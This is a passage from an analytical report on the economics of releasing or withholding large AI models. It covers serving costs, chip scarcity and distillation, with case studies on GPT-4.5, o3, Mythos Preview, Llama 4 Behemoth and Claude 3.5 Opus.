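When Meta published the weights that September as part of Llama 3.2, its licence gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal versions. Europeans could still use the text-only versions and products that others had built on the multimodal ones. Because the weights were open, the licence was the only real barrier to using the multimodal versions in the EU.

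The possible fine helps explain Meta's choice. EU data-protection law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $5.4 billion for Meta, based on its 2023 revenue of roughly $135 billion. Even a 1% chance of the maximum fine would have an expected cost of $54 million, while Meta earned little directly from a model it gave away. Meta was also lobbying for looser rules at the time, and withholding a model put pressure on regulators. In May 2025 the Irish commission let Meta go ahead with training on European posts, after the company had given users clearer notices and an easier way to object.

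### Powers proposed in Congress

Three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026, and none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

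Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest in restricting release, by requiring developers to get approval before launching an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

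If a regulator can only block launches, a developer may release its model unless officials find a problem in time, whereas a requirement for approval makes the developer wait until officials finish their review, so an understaffed regulator could delay a safe model for months. Requiring approval would not rule out a case like Fable 5's, since Amazon's report reached officials only after the Commerce Department's agencies had reportedly cleared the model. Congress would still have to decide what evidence justifies withdrawing a model already on sale.

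## The cost of serving a large model

A model that is safe and legal to sell may still cost too much to run, or tie up chips that the developer could put to better use. Serving cost depends mainly on the model's active parameters, the learned numbers used to produce each token. Tokens are short words or parts of words, and they are the units that models read and write and that customers pay for. Some models use all their parameters for every token, while others are divided into parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but only 49 billion active ones.

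### From operations to dollars

For each token, a chip does roughly one multiplication and one addition with every active parameter. A model with N active parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token, and a chip that performs F useful operations a second produces

tokens per second = F / 2N

The cost follows from the price of an hour on the chip:

cost per million tokens = hourly price / millions of tokens produced per hour

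Suppose a chip performs 6×10^14 useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour. These round numbers are close to those for Nvidia's H100. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes that an H100 can sustain about 7×10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 1 trillion | 50 billion |
| Operations per token | 2 trillion | 100 billion |
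| Tokens per second | 300 | 6,000 |
| Tokens per hour | 1.08 million | 21.6 million |
| Cost per million tokens | $2.78 | $0.14 |

The large model costs 20 times as much per token because it has 20 times as many active parameters. The developer also has to spread it over at least 13 H100 chips, because it takes up 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter and each chip holds 80. The table shows what each chip contributes.

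### Why real costs are higher

The calculation assumes that the chip is always doing arithmetic, but it spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, which is slower. Suppose each parameter is two bytes and the chip can read 3×10^12 bytes a second. In the time it takes to fetch one parameter, the chip could do 400 operations, enough to use that parameter for 200 tokens. If only one customer is waiting for an answer, the chip uses the parameter for one token and then sits idle until the next one arrives.

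Developers get around this by answering many requests in one batch. The chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for every request. With 200 requests, the large model costs $2.78 per million tokens, as in the table. With 20, fetching takes as long but yields a tenth as many tokens, so the cost rises to about $28. With a single request it would be $556. Above 200 requests the cost stops falling, because the chip's arithmetic speed becomes the limit. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) derives the same pattern for a model's final layer, where the cost per token falls in proportion to batch size and then levels off.

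Models built from experts need even larger batches. If each token uses one expert in eight, chosen at random, Erdil's formula implies that a batch of 20 tokens will use about 93% of the experts. The chip must then read nearly the whole model while doing only an eighth of the arithmetic, so it needs a batch about eight times as large to use its full computing capacity. A model with few active parameters is therefore cheap to run only if many people use it at once.

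Large batches also make each customer wait longer for every token. A developer can speed up the model by spreading it over more chips, but the chips then spend time passing results to one another. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, would cost about $0.11 per million tokens if H100s did nothing but its arithmetic, and about $0.70 at a speed that customers would probably choose. Some developers charge extra for faster output. Kan and colleagues describe a "fast mode" that produces tokens two and a half times as fast for six times the price.

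Long inputs add a separate cost, because a model stores data about each token it reads and must read all of that data, called the key-value cache, every time it writes a new token. Customers in a batch can share the model's parameters, but each has a separate cache, so a bigger batch doesn't spread the cost of reading it. For Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the cache takes up about 360 kilobytes per token. After an input of 100,000 tokens, the chips must read 36 gigabytes to write each new token. Erdil calculates that this reading costs $6.06 per million tokens written. The arithmetic with the model's parameters would cost about $0.20 at the same hardware prices.

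Developers can reduce these costs after training. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two cuts Erdil's estimate for Llama 3 70B from $0.70 to $0.37, and using half a byte cuts it to $0.23, though the lower precision can make the model less accurate. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. When the guesses are plausible, this roughly doubles the speed of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at a given cost. This engineering takes time, so a developer with an expensive model has a reason to delay release even if it has no doubts about safety.

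### Competition for chips

Chips are scarce, and a chip serving one model can't serve another, so a developer may hold back a model that it could sell for more than it costs to run.

Suppose the small model in the table sells for $1 per million tokens. A chip running it produces 21.6 million tokens an hour and so earns $21.60. If the large model sells for $10 per million, a chip running it earns $10.80 an hour. That is more than three times the $3 an hour the chip costs, so the large model looks very profitable on its own. But if customers want more of the small model than the developer's chips can supply, the developer gives up $10.80 in revenue for each hour a chip runs the large model instead. The large model would have to sell for $20 per million tokens to earn as much per chip as the small one.

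Serving cost (C) in the decision rule from the start of this report should then include what the chips would have earned elsewhere, here $21.60 an hour rather than $3. The same applies if the developer wants the chips for its own research.

The argument holds only while demand for the small model at $1 is unmet and the developer cannot rent more chips. Once that demand is met, an extra chip running the small model earns nothing, and the large model is worth selling at anything above $3 an hour. If the developer can rent more chips, it can serve both models. Because both conditions can change, a shortage is more likely to delay a release than to prevent it for good. A developer can also raise the price of the large model until demand falls to what its chips can supply, so scarcity should lead to a high price or limited access more often than to a refusal to sell.

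### Cost per task

Customers care less about the price of a token than about the price of getting something done:

cost per solved task = price per token × tokens per attempt / chance of success

A larger model may need fewer tokens because it makes fewer false starts. Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Mythos #3* that Claude Opus 4.6 used 4.9 times as many tokens as Anthropic's Mythos Preview on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Mythos's tokens cost five times as much, so the total cost was about the same. If Opus needed 490,000 tokens per question and Mythos 100,000, all billed at the price for output tokens, an attempt would cost $12.25 with Opus and $12.50 with Mythos. Mythos was right 86.9% of the time and Opus 83.7%, so a correct answer would cost about $14.40 with Mythos and $14.60 with Opus.

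Kan and colleagues think cost per task determines what developers can charge. Measuring cost per task also weakens the argument from scarcity. If a large model takes five times as much chip time per token as a small one but needs a fifth as many tokens, the two take the same chip time per task, so selling the large model doesn't displace other work.

That won't hold for every kind of work, since a model can't save many tokens on a question with a one-line answer. Mowshowitz thought that for many purposes, especially outside coding, people would only occasionally want Mythos because it was slower and cost much more. A developer with a large model may therefore do best to sell it for long, difficult tasks and use a cheaper model for the rest.

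### GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of a developer limiting a model because it was expensive to run. It came out of a project code-named Orion, which was meant to produce GPT-4's successor. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, a summary of a December 2024 Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI had by then worked on Orion for more than 18 months and done at least two large training runs. Microsoft, its biggest investor, had expected the model by mid-2024. The Journal article, Seetharaman's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (2024), put the cost of each run at about half a billion dollars.

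Orion's results were disappointing for what it cost. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s next-gen Orion model is hitting a serious bottleneck* reports that OpenAI employees told The Information the improvement over GPT-4 was "far smaller" than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They also said that Orion struggled with coding and might cost more to run.

Some outsiders doubted that cost alone would keep such a model off the market. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted that OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for its best reasoning model. It argued that if OpenAI had a dramatically better large model, the company would sell it at whatever price made it profitable, so not having released Orion suggested that the model wasn't that good.

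OpenAI did release Orion two months later, on 27 February 2025, as GPT-4.5 (Fortune, 2025). It charged developers $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) lists GPT-4o, the company's widely used model, at $2.50 and $10, so GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much for reading and 15 times as much for writing.

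It was better than GPT-4o, but not by enough to justify that price for most uses. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), the company reported that human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's between 57% and 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question. On two of the academic tests, OpenAI's much smaller reasoning model o3-mini did far better than either:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
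|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

OpenAI also didn't have enough chips. In a post quoted by TechPowerUp, Altman called GPT-4.5 "a giant, expensive model" and wrote that the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that run its models. He had wanted to release it to subscribers on the $20 and $200 plans at the same time, but those on the $20 plan had to wait until the following week, when OpenAI expected tens of thousands more chips. The delay lasted only about a week and affected only some customers, but the evidence that a chip shortage caused it is good, because Altman gave that reason at the time and said the new chips would end the wait.

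On the day it launched GPT-4.5, OpenAI wrote that it was still deciding whether to offer the model through its programming interface in the long term, as it balanced "supporting current capabilities with building future models". Within seven weeks, on 14 April, OpenAI (2025) launched GPT-4.1 and announced that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the interface on 14 July. It said the new model was as good or better in many important ways, and much cheaper and faster. A spokesperson told TechCrunch, in a story republished by Ammon News, that the company was withdrawing GPT-4.5 from the interface "to prioritize building future models". Subscribers could still use it in ChatGPT.

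GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million tokens read, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*, less than 3% of GPT-4.5's price. Some developers still wanted to keep GPT-4.5. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, one user didn't mind the slower answers and would have paid more to keep it. OpenAI hasn't published what GPT-4.5 cost to run, so outsiders can't tell whether it lost money at $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written. Even if the model was profitable, OpenAI may have had a better use for the chips, as the spokesperson's mention of future models suggests.

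The effect of GPT-4.5's cost can't be separated from that of its weak results, because a price 15 to 30 times higher would have mattered less if the model had been much better. Kan and colleagues later called GPT-4.5 a failure. OpenAI had still put it on sale, which fits the prediction that developers respond to expense with high prices and limited access before they withhold a model.

### The o3 that OpenAI previewed and the o3 it sold

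A model can also be expensive to serve because it uses many tokens, even if each one is fairly cheap. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, writes a long chain of thought for each answer. When OpenAI previewed it in December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it at two settings on its well-known set of visual puzzles. At the cheaper setting, o3 made six attempts at each puzzle and scored 75.7%, which the foundation estimated cost about $20 a puzzle. At the more expensive setting, it used 172 times as much computing and scored 87.5%. If the cost rose in proportion, that was more than $3,400 a puzzle.

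The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the one that had made headlines four months earlier. It used less computing per answer than the earlier version, which had needed a huge amount to reach its best score. The foundation tested the released version at medium effort, and it scored 53%. OpenAI later priced it at $2 per million tokens read, the same as GPT-4.1.

Cost is the obvious reason for the difference, since few people would pay thousands of dollars to have a puzzle solved, but this is an inference. Cost also explains the change in the model better than it explains the four-month wait. OpenAI had invited outside safety researchers to test o3 in December, and wanted a version suited to chat and everyday products.

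### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic's main stated reason for restricting Mythos Preview was fear of misuse, but its leaked draft announcement also mentioned cost. According to WaveSpeed's *Claude Mythos API & Pricing* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the draft that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and would be very expensive for customers too. It added that it was working to make the model much more efficient before any general release.

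WaveSpeed sells AI services and quoted the draft second-hand, but Anthropic acknowledged that the leaked documents were early drafts, and the remark fits the price it later set. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, five times the price of Opus 4.6. The draft is useful evidence because Anthropic wrote it before the launch and gave both reasons. Anthropic treated efficiency as something to achieve before general release, so cost was at least part of its plan for the timing.

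Limiting the model to selected partners kept the demand for chips small. Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits for them, enough to buy 800 billion written tokens at the listed price. If Mythos Preview ran exactly like the trillion-parameter model in the first table, about a thousand chips could produce that many tokens in a month. The real number of chips would be higher, for the reasons already given, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed the model's size. Still, a general release would have needed far more chips.

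Anthropic may not have had enough computing capacity to offer Mythos widely, even if the model had been safe. Mowshowitz cites the technology analyst Ben Thompson as one of many who noted the shortage. Thompson's solution was to raise prices. Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic would do so, and expected that even at $25 and $125, demand would overwhelm its servers until it got more capacity. He thought access might stay limited well after the danger to cybersecurity had passed, unless OpenAI released something similar. He also thought a wide release would have been unsafe, so he saw the shortage as an additional reason to limit access.

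Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI went further and told investors the delay was due to a lack of computing power. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for those investors' money, so it had reason to say its rival was short of chips rather than that it had a model too powerful to sell. OpenAI's account therefore adds little to the evidence from Anthropic's own draft.

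Two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale at $10 and $50, 60% less than Mythos Preview. It described Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. The price cut alone isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic had made the model cheaper to run, had better chips, or accepted a smaller profit. Competition may also have played a part, because OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30 since April.

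The launch announcement contains better evidence of a shortage. Customers who paid by the token could use Fable 5 without restriction from the first day. Subscribers, who pay a fixed monthly fee, were to have it at no extra cost for only two weeks. After 22 June they would have to buy credits to go on using it, and Anthropic aimed to restore it to their plans "when sufficient capacity allows". The distinction makes commercial sense. A customer who pays by the token brings in more money with each request, whereas a subscriber who uses the model more takes up chips without paying anything extra. (The government's June order disrupted this plan.)

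By Anthropic's account, limited capacity affected who could use Fable 5 and on what terms, but it did not stop the company from launching the model. Capacity was probably at least as tight in April, when each token cost customers two and a half times as much. If Mythos Preview had been harmless, Anthropic would probably have offered it at a high price and to some customers before others, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. OpenAI sold that model to any developer at $75 and $150, more than Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview, while publicly acknowledging a chip shortage. Expense alone is therefore unlikely to have kept Mythos Preview off general sale altogether.

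The lower price and the new classifiers arrived together, so the launch date can't show how much cost contributed to the two-month wait. Mythos 5 cost the same as Fable 5 but stayed restricted. By November, Anthropic was charging $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview, but still required vetting. Cost cannot explain that restriction, since anyone could buy the same model with safeguards. Cost remains a plausible second reason for the wait between April and June.

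## Large models kept in-house to train cheaper ones

A developer whose model is too expensive for most customers can still profit from it through distillation, which uses the large model (the teacher) to train a smaller one (the student). If it works, customers get much of the teacher's ability at the student's serving cost, and the developer may never put the teacher on sale. Demand for such students is strong. According to *RAPID* (2026), the best open models, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, now come close to the leading commercial ones but cost too much to run for many uses in healthcare, law and finance.

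### How a student learns from a teacher

Given a piece of text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In ordinary pretraining, the developer adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that follows in the text. In distillation, the developer runs the same text through a large teacher model and a smaller student model, then adjusts the student so that its probabilities for all the tokens move closer to the teacher's.

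Suppose the text is "The cat slept on the mat", the models have read as far as "the", and their vocabulary has only three words:

| Next word | Student now | Target from the text | Target from the teacher | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 50% | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| sofa | 20% | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |
| moon | 30% | 0% | 5% | 2.5% |

Suppose a small "student" model is trained on a sentence about where a cat slept, and the next word is neither "sofa" nor "moon". Training on the text alone pushes the probabilities of both words towards zero, although a cat could easily have slept on a sofa. The large "teacher" model's probabilities contain more information, because they show that "sofa" is five times as likely as "moon". The student would have to train on many sentences about sleeping cats to learn that from text.

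Developers usually combine the two targets. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, write the quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss, as

loss = (1 − α) × (−ln p) + α × KL

Here p is the student's probability for the word that actually came next. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is the sum, over all possible next words, of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The developer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the teacher gets.

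In the example, −ln 0.5 is 0.693. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.2) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.3), or 0.202. With α at 0.5, the loss is 0.447. Reducing the loss moves the student towards the last column of the table, so "moon" loses far more probability than "sofa". The developer repeats this for trillions of tokens, changing the student's weights slightly each time and leaving the teacher's unchanged.

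A teacher may give one word a probability of 99.9%, so the differences among the others are tiny. The developer can flatten the list with a setting called temperature, τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 70%, 25% and 5% become 54%, 32% and 14%. The developer flattens the student's list in the same way before comparing the two. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) includes temperature in its formula, but the researchers got their best students at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

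Researchers disagree about whether a student should train on the true next word as well as the teacher's probabilities. Lu and Liu generally got worse students when they used the teacher's probabilities alone. Busbridge and colleagues found that doing so made no significant difference, and the French developer Mistral reports in *Ministral 3* (2026) that it worked better than any mixture of the two. The strength of the teacher may explain some of this disagreement, because a student has more need of the real text to correct a weak teacher's mistakes. For predicting text like the training data, Lu and Liu got the best results with a weight of 0.2 on the probabilities from their smallest teachers, and 0.8 on those from their largest once it was reasonably well trained.

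### Teaching through text and scores

The developer can also have the large model write text and then train the small one on it as if it were ordinary text. People often call this distillation too. In the example, the student would see "mat" in about 70 of every 100 sentences and "sofa" in about 25, so it would need many sentences to learn what a single list of probabilities contains. But a large model can write material that doesn't exist elsewhere, such as worked solutions to new mathematics problems. *RAPID* notes that the results depend heavily on how good and varied that material is.

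Wolfe's *Llama 4* describes an intermediate method called hard distillation. The developer trains the student on existing text, but treats the teacher's most likely next word as the correct answer and discards the other probabilities.

The developer can also use the large model as a judge. The small model writes several answers, the large model scores them, and training makes the small model more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring ones. With this method, the small model is trained on its own answers rather than on text written by the large model.

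| Method | What the student learns from | What the large model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | A probability for every token at every point in the text | Read all the training text |
| Training on written text | The words the large model chose | Write every example, including any the developer discards |
| Scoring answers | Which of its own answers were better | Read and judge those answers |

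A developer can get more out of a teacher model it owns than anyone else could, because it can see the model's full output probabilities and internal activity, while a rival distilling a public model usually sees only its text. The developer gets this benefit even if it never sells access to the teacher. Distillation methods also differ greatly in cost, so a report that one model "was used to train" another is hard to assess unless it specifies the method.

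### When a student pays for itself

A model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations to read or write a token, as the previous section explained. Training takes about three times as many, 6N, because the computer also has to work out how to change each parameter. If the student has N_S active parameters, the teacher has N_T, and both go through D tokens of training text, then

training the student = 6·N_S·D

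running the teacher over the same text = 2·N_T·D

Once the student is ready, each token that it serves in place of the teacher saves 2·(N_T − N_S) operations. The student has paid for itself when the number of tokens served reaches

(6·N_S·D + 2·N_T·D) / (2·(N_T − N_S))

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives realistic sizes for a teacher and a student model. The unreleased teacher, Behemoth, has 288 billion active parameters, and the student, Maverick, has 17 billion. With 30 trillion training tokens, training Maverick takes 3.1×10^24 operations and running Behemoth takes 1.7×10^25. Serving Maverick instead of Behemoth saves 5.4×10^11 operations per token, so the developer recoups the computation used in training after serving about 37.5 trillion tokens.

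That figure is too high for Maverick, because 30 trillion is roughly the size of Behemoth's training mixture. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of Meta's disclosures, gives about 22 trillion tokens for Maverick, which lowers the break-even point to 27.5 trillion. Both break-even points are about 1.25 times the amount of training text. The break-even point is always close to the amount of training text when the teacher is much larger than the student, because running the teacher over one token of training text takes as much compute as serving one token with it.

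A developer serving a trillion tokens a day would reach the break-even point of 27.5 trillion in four weeks, while one serving 10 billion a day would need seven and a half years. Distillation therefore suits mass-market products much better than niche ones. In dollars, the student pays for itself sooner than the count of operations implies, because a teacher processing training text uses its chips more fully than a model generating answers for customers.

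Like the decision rule at the start of this report, this calculation treats the teacher's training as a sunk cost. That is right for a developer that already has a large model and is deciding what to do with it. A developer deciding whether to build a teacher for this one student would have to add the compute needed to train it, which is 6·N_T·D, or about 5.2×10^25 operations in the 30-trillion-token case. The break-even point would then rise from 37.5 trillion tokens to about 133 trillion.

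This gives the developer a reason to make a student, but not to withhold the teacher, since the developer could sell both. Whether to withhold the teacher depends on how many customers would still want it once the student is available. The decision rule should therefore count only the revenue (R) and serving cost (C) that the teacher would add to the student's.

As an invented example, suppose a large model would bring in $900 million if sold alone. If the developer also sells a good student model, most customers choose the student, and the large model adds only $100 million of revenue. It costs $60 million to serve, plus $70 million to finish its post-training, test it and build its safeguards, so the developer would lose $30 million by releasing it. With a weaker student, the large model might add $200 million and cost $120 million to serve, and releasing it would earn $10 million after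 the same $70 million of preparation. Low demand would also raise the large model's cost per token, since it would run in smaller batches.

A developer has the most reason to keep a large "teacher" model in-house when the cheaper "student" model trained from it is nearly as good. Even then, the teacher still has some value because it can train other students.

### When a stronger teacher stops helping

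Busbridge and colleagues trained student and teacher models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for how well a student will predict text. The teacher's size and the amount of text it was trained on affected the student only through how well the teacher itself predicted text.

"Distillation Scaling Laws" found that distillation beats ordinary training only when two conditions are met. First, the student's training must be fairly short for its size. With enough text, a small model learns as much as it can hold without a teacher, while a student copying an imperfect teacher also copies its mistakes. Second, the teacher must already exist or have other uses. A developer that wants a single small model and has no teacher should spend all its compute on training that model directly.

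Busbridge and colleagues describe a "capacity gap", where improving the teacher helps the student up to a point and then makes it worse. As the teacher improves, its probabilities become harder for a small student to match.

Lu and Liu found the same pattern when they trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using 24 different teachers. The table shows how much some of those teachers improved its average accuracy on 15 tests, compared with the same student trained without a teacher:

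| Teacher's parameters | Teacher trained on 30 billion tokens | Teacher trained on 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| 8.0 billion | 4.3% | 2.8% |

Among the teachers trained for longest, the one the same size as the student helped most. Training the largest teacher on ten times as much text made it better at predicting text but worse at teaching. The differences are small and the test scores noisy, so the exact order may not mean much. But even a teacher smaller than the student, trained on less text, improved the student a little. Lu and Liu point out that developers training a frontier model often have only the previous generation to teach it. These results suggest that an older model could still be useful.

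Mistral made its Ministral 3 models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, from its 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1. It removed the parts of the large model that seemed to matter least, trained what was left to match the original's probabilities, and then cut again to make the next size down. Mistral found that using a stronger model as the teacher did not produce a better student in pretraining but did in post-training, so it used the stronger Mistral Medium 3 for post-training.

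*Ministral 3* also shows that a student tends to lose factual knowledge. The raw 14-billion-parameter model scored higher than its teacher on a mathematics test (67.6% against 55.8%), possibly because its training text was different. But on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 74.9% and the teacher 79.3%, while the 3-billion-parameter model scored only 59.2%. Small models have less room for facts, so a developer that sells only the student gives up some customers who need broad knowledge, even if the student reasons as well as the teacher.

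These results weaken the case for training a giant model just to teach with. Beyond some size, it may teach a small student no better than a medium-sized model that costs much less to run. Mistral also found that post-trained teachers produced better students than teachers that had only been pretrained, and that teachers trained on human preferences were better still. A developer that wants the best teacher must therefore do much of the work needed to sell it. However, *Distillation Scaling Laws* and Lu and Liu's study both covered models far smaller than today's frontier models. Maverick trained on about 43 times as many tokens as the longest run in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at that scale.

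### Llama 4 Behemoth

Behemoth is the best-documented large model that a developer used as a teacher and never released. Meta announced it on 5 April 2025 together with two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, whose weights it published the same day:

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | Yes |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | Yes |
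| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | No |

Meta described Behemoth as its most powerful model yet "to serve as a teacher for our new models". Meta used codistillation, in which the developer collects the teacher's probabilities while the teacher is still being trained. Behemoth had to process the training text anyway, so Meta could use the same calculations to teach Maverick. Meta ran Behemoth separately only on text that it later added to Maverick's training. It also varied α, the balance between the true next word and the teacher's probabilities, during training rather than fixing it in advance.

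Meta's published figures allow a rough estimate of the computing this saved. Each chip performed 390 trillion operations a second while training Behemoth. At that speed, running Behemoth over Maverick's 22 trillion tokens would have taken about 9 million chip-hours, nearly four times the 2.38 million that *The Llama 4 Herd* lists for training Maverick. If Behemoth had processed all of those tokens during its own training, no separate run would have been needed, and the break-even point would fall from 27.5 trillion tokens to about 4 trillion. Meta said only that codistillation covered most of the text, so the true figure lies somewhere between the two.

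In codistillation, much of the teaching happens before the teacher model has finished training. Meta had already released the two smaller models by the time it had to decide whether to release Behemoth, so nothing it did with Behemoth could change their quality.

Accounts differ on whether Meta also distilled Scout from Behemoth. Meta's announcement says it distilled both Scout and Maverick from Behemoth but describes codistillation only for Maverick. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names only Maverick and says Meta had not disclosed the details of distillation. A shorter item from the same company, *Meta releases Llama 4 models, claiming superior performance*, says Meta distilled both, as do Crouse (2025), in *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*, and the research firm SemiAnalysis. Most of these writers were probably relying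 on Meta's general statement, so their agreement adds little evidence. Meta may well have used Behemoth for Scout in some way, but it has not described how.

In April, Meta said it was holding Behemoth back because the model was "still training". In May, according to Crouse, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had first planned to launch Behemoth at its April developer conference, then postponed it to June, and then to the autumn. Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, relays the Journal's explanation that engineers had struggled to improve the model substantially, and notes that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. Some employees doubted that Behemoth improved enough on earlier models to justify a release.

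In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because of poor results in internal tests. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta Plans to Abandon Llama 4 Behemoth. But Why?* reports that the teams working on the model stopped testing it once Meta had set up its new superintelligence laboratory. According to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025), the Times reported in August that the laboratory's head, Alexandr Wang, and his team had abandoned Behemoth and were building a new model from scratch. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* adds that the team was considering keeping the new model's weights private.

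All of this came from unnamed sources, but two newspapers reported it over four months, and their accounts agree. Meta's public reply did not contradict them. A spokesperson said the company would keep releasing leading open models but added, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically", according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a copy of a TechCrunch story.

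In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), who work for SemiAnalysis rather than Meta, describe what they believe were the technical causes of Behemoth's failure. To save memory, Meta had split long texts into blocks. In most of Behemoth's layers, a token at the start of a block had no access to the text before it, which would make it hard for the model to follow a chain of reasoning longer than one block. Partway through training, Meta also changed the method for assigning tokens to the model's experts, and started using text from its own web crawler, which it struggled to clean. They say Meta salvaged something from the failure by using Behemoth as a teacher.

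Whether Behemoth counts as weak depends on which models it is compared with. By Meta's account, it beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that it fell behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. According to Analytics India Magazine, Meta's staff worried that Behemoth would not live up to the company's public claims.

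Most of the evidence suggests that Meta meant to release Behemoth, although the word "teacher" in the announcement suggests that it might have been meant to stay in-house. Meta wrote that it was "not yet" releasing the model, and the reported launch dates suggest that it intended to. The cost is also hard to justify if Meta never planned a release. A comment in the forum thread *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* estimated that training Behemoth took 5×10^25 operations, about eight times as many as Scout and Maverick needed together. At 390 trillion operations a second and $3 an hour for each chip, that would cost about $110 million. If Busbridge and colleagues' results hold for models this large, Meta would have done better to use that computing to train the two small models directly, unless it also planned to use Behemoth for something else.

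Serving cost does not explain Meta's decision not to release Behemoth's weights. Releasing them would have cost Meta little, because the people who downloaded the model would have paid to run it. The benefit would have been limited, though, because few people could have run it. Even at one byte per parameter, Behemoth would fill 25 H100 chips, while a compressed version of Scout fits on one.

Meta most likely built Behemoth both to train smaller models and to release, then dropped the release after that training because Behemoth's performance was disappointing. The training probably made that decision easier, because Meta had already got some return on its money and the public had two models that contained part of what Behemoth had learned. But there is no good evidence that Meta held Behemoth back in order to train other models with it.

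### Claude 3.5 Opus

In 2024 Anthropic's models came in three sizes: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the largest. The company launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and said 3.5 Opus would follow before the end of the year. In October it launched an improved Sonnet under the same name, but it never released 3.5 Opus.

That December, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Laws*, another SemiAnalysis article, that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus and that it had performed well. Instead of selling it, they said, Anthropic had used it to write training data and score answers, which, along with user data, made the October Sonnet much better than the June one. They argued that selling Opus too would have made no economic sense, because these improvements hardly changed the cost of serving Sonnet.

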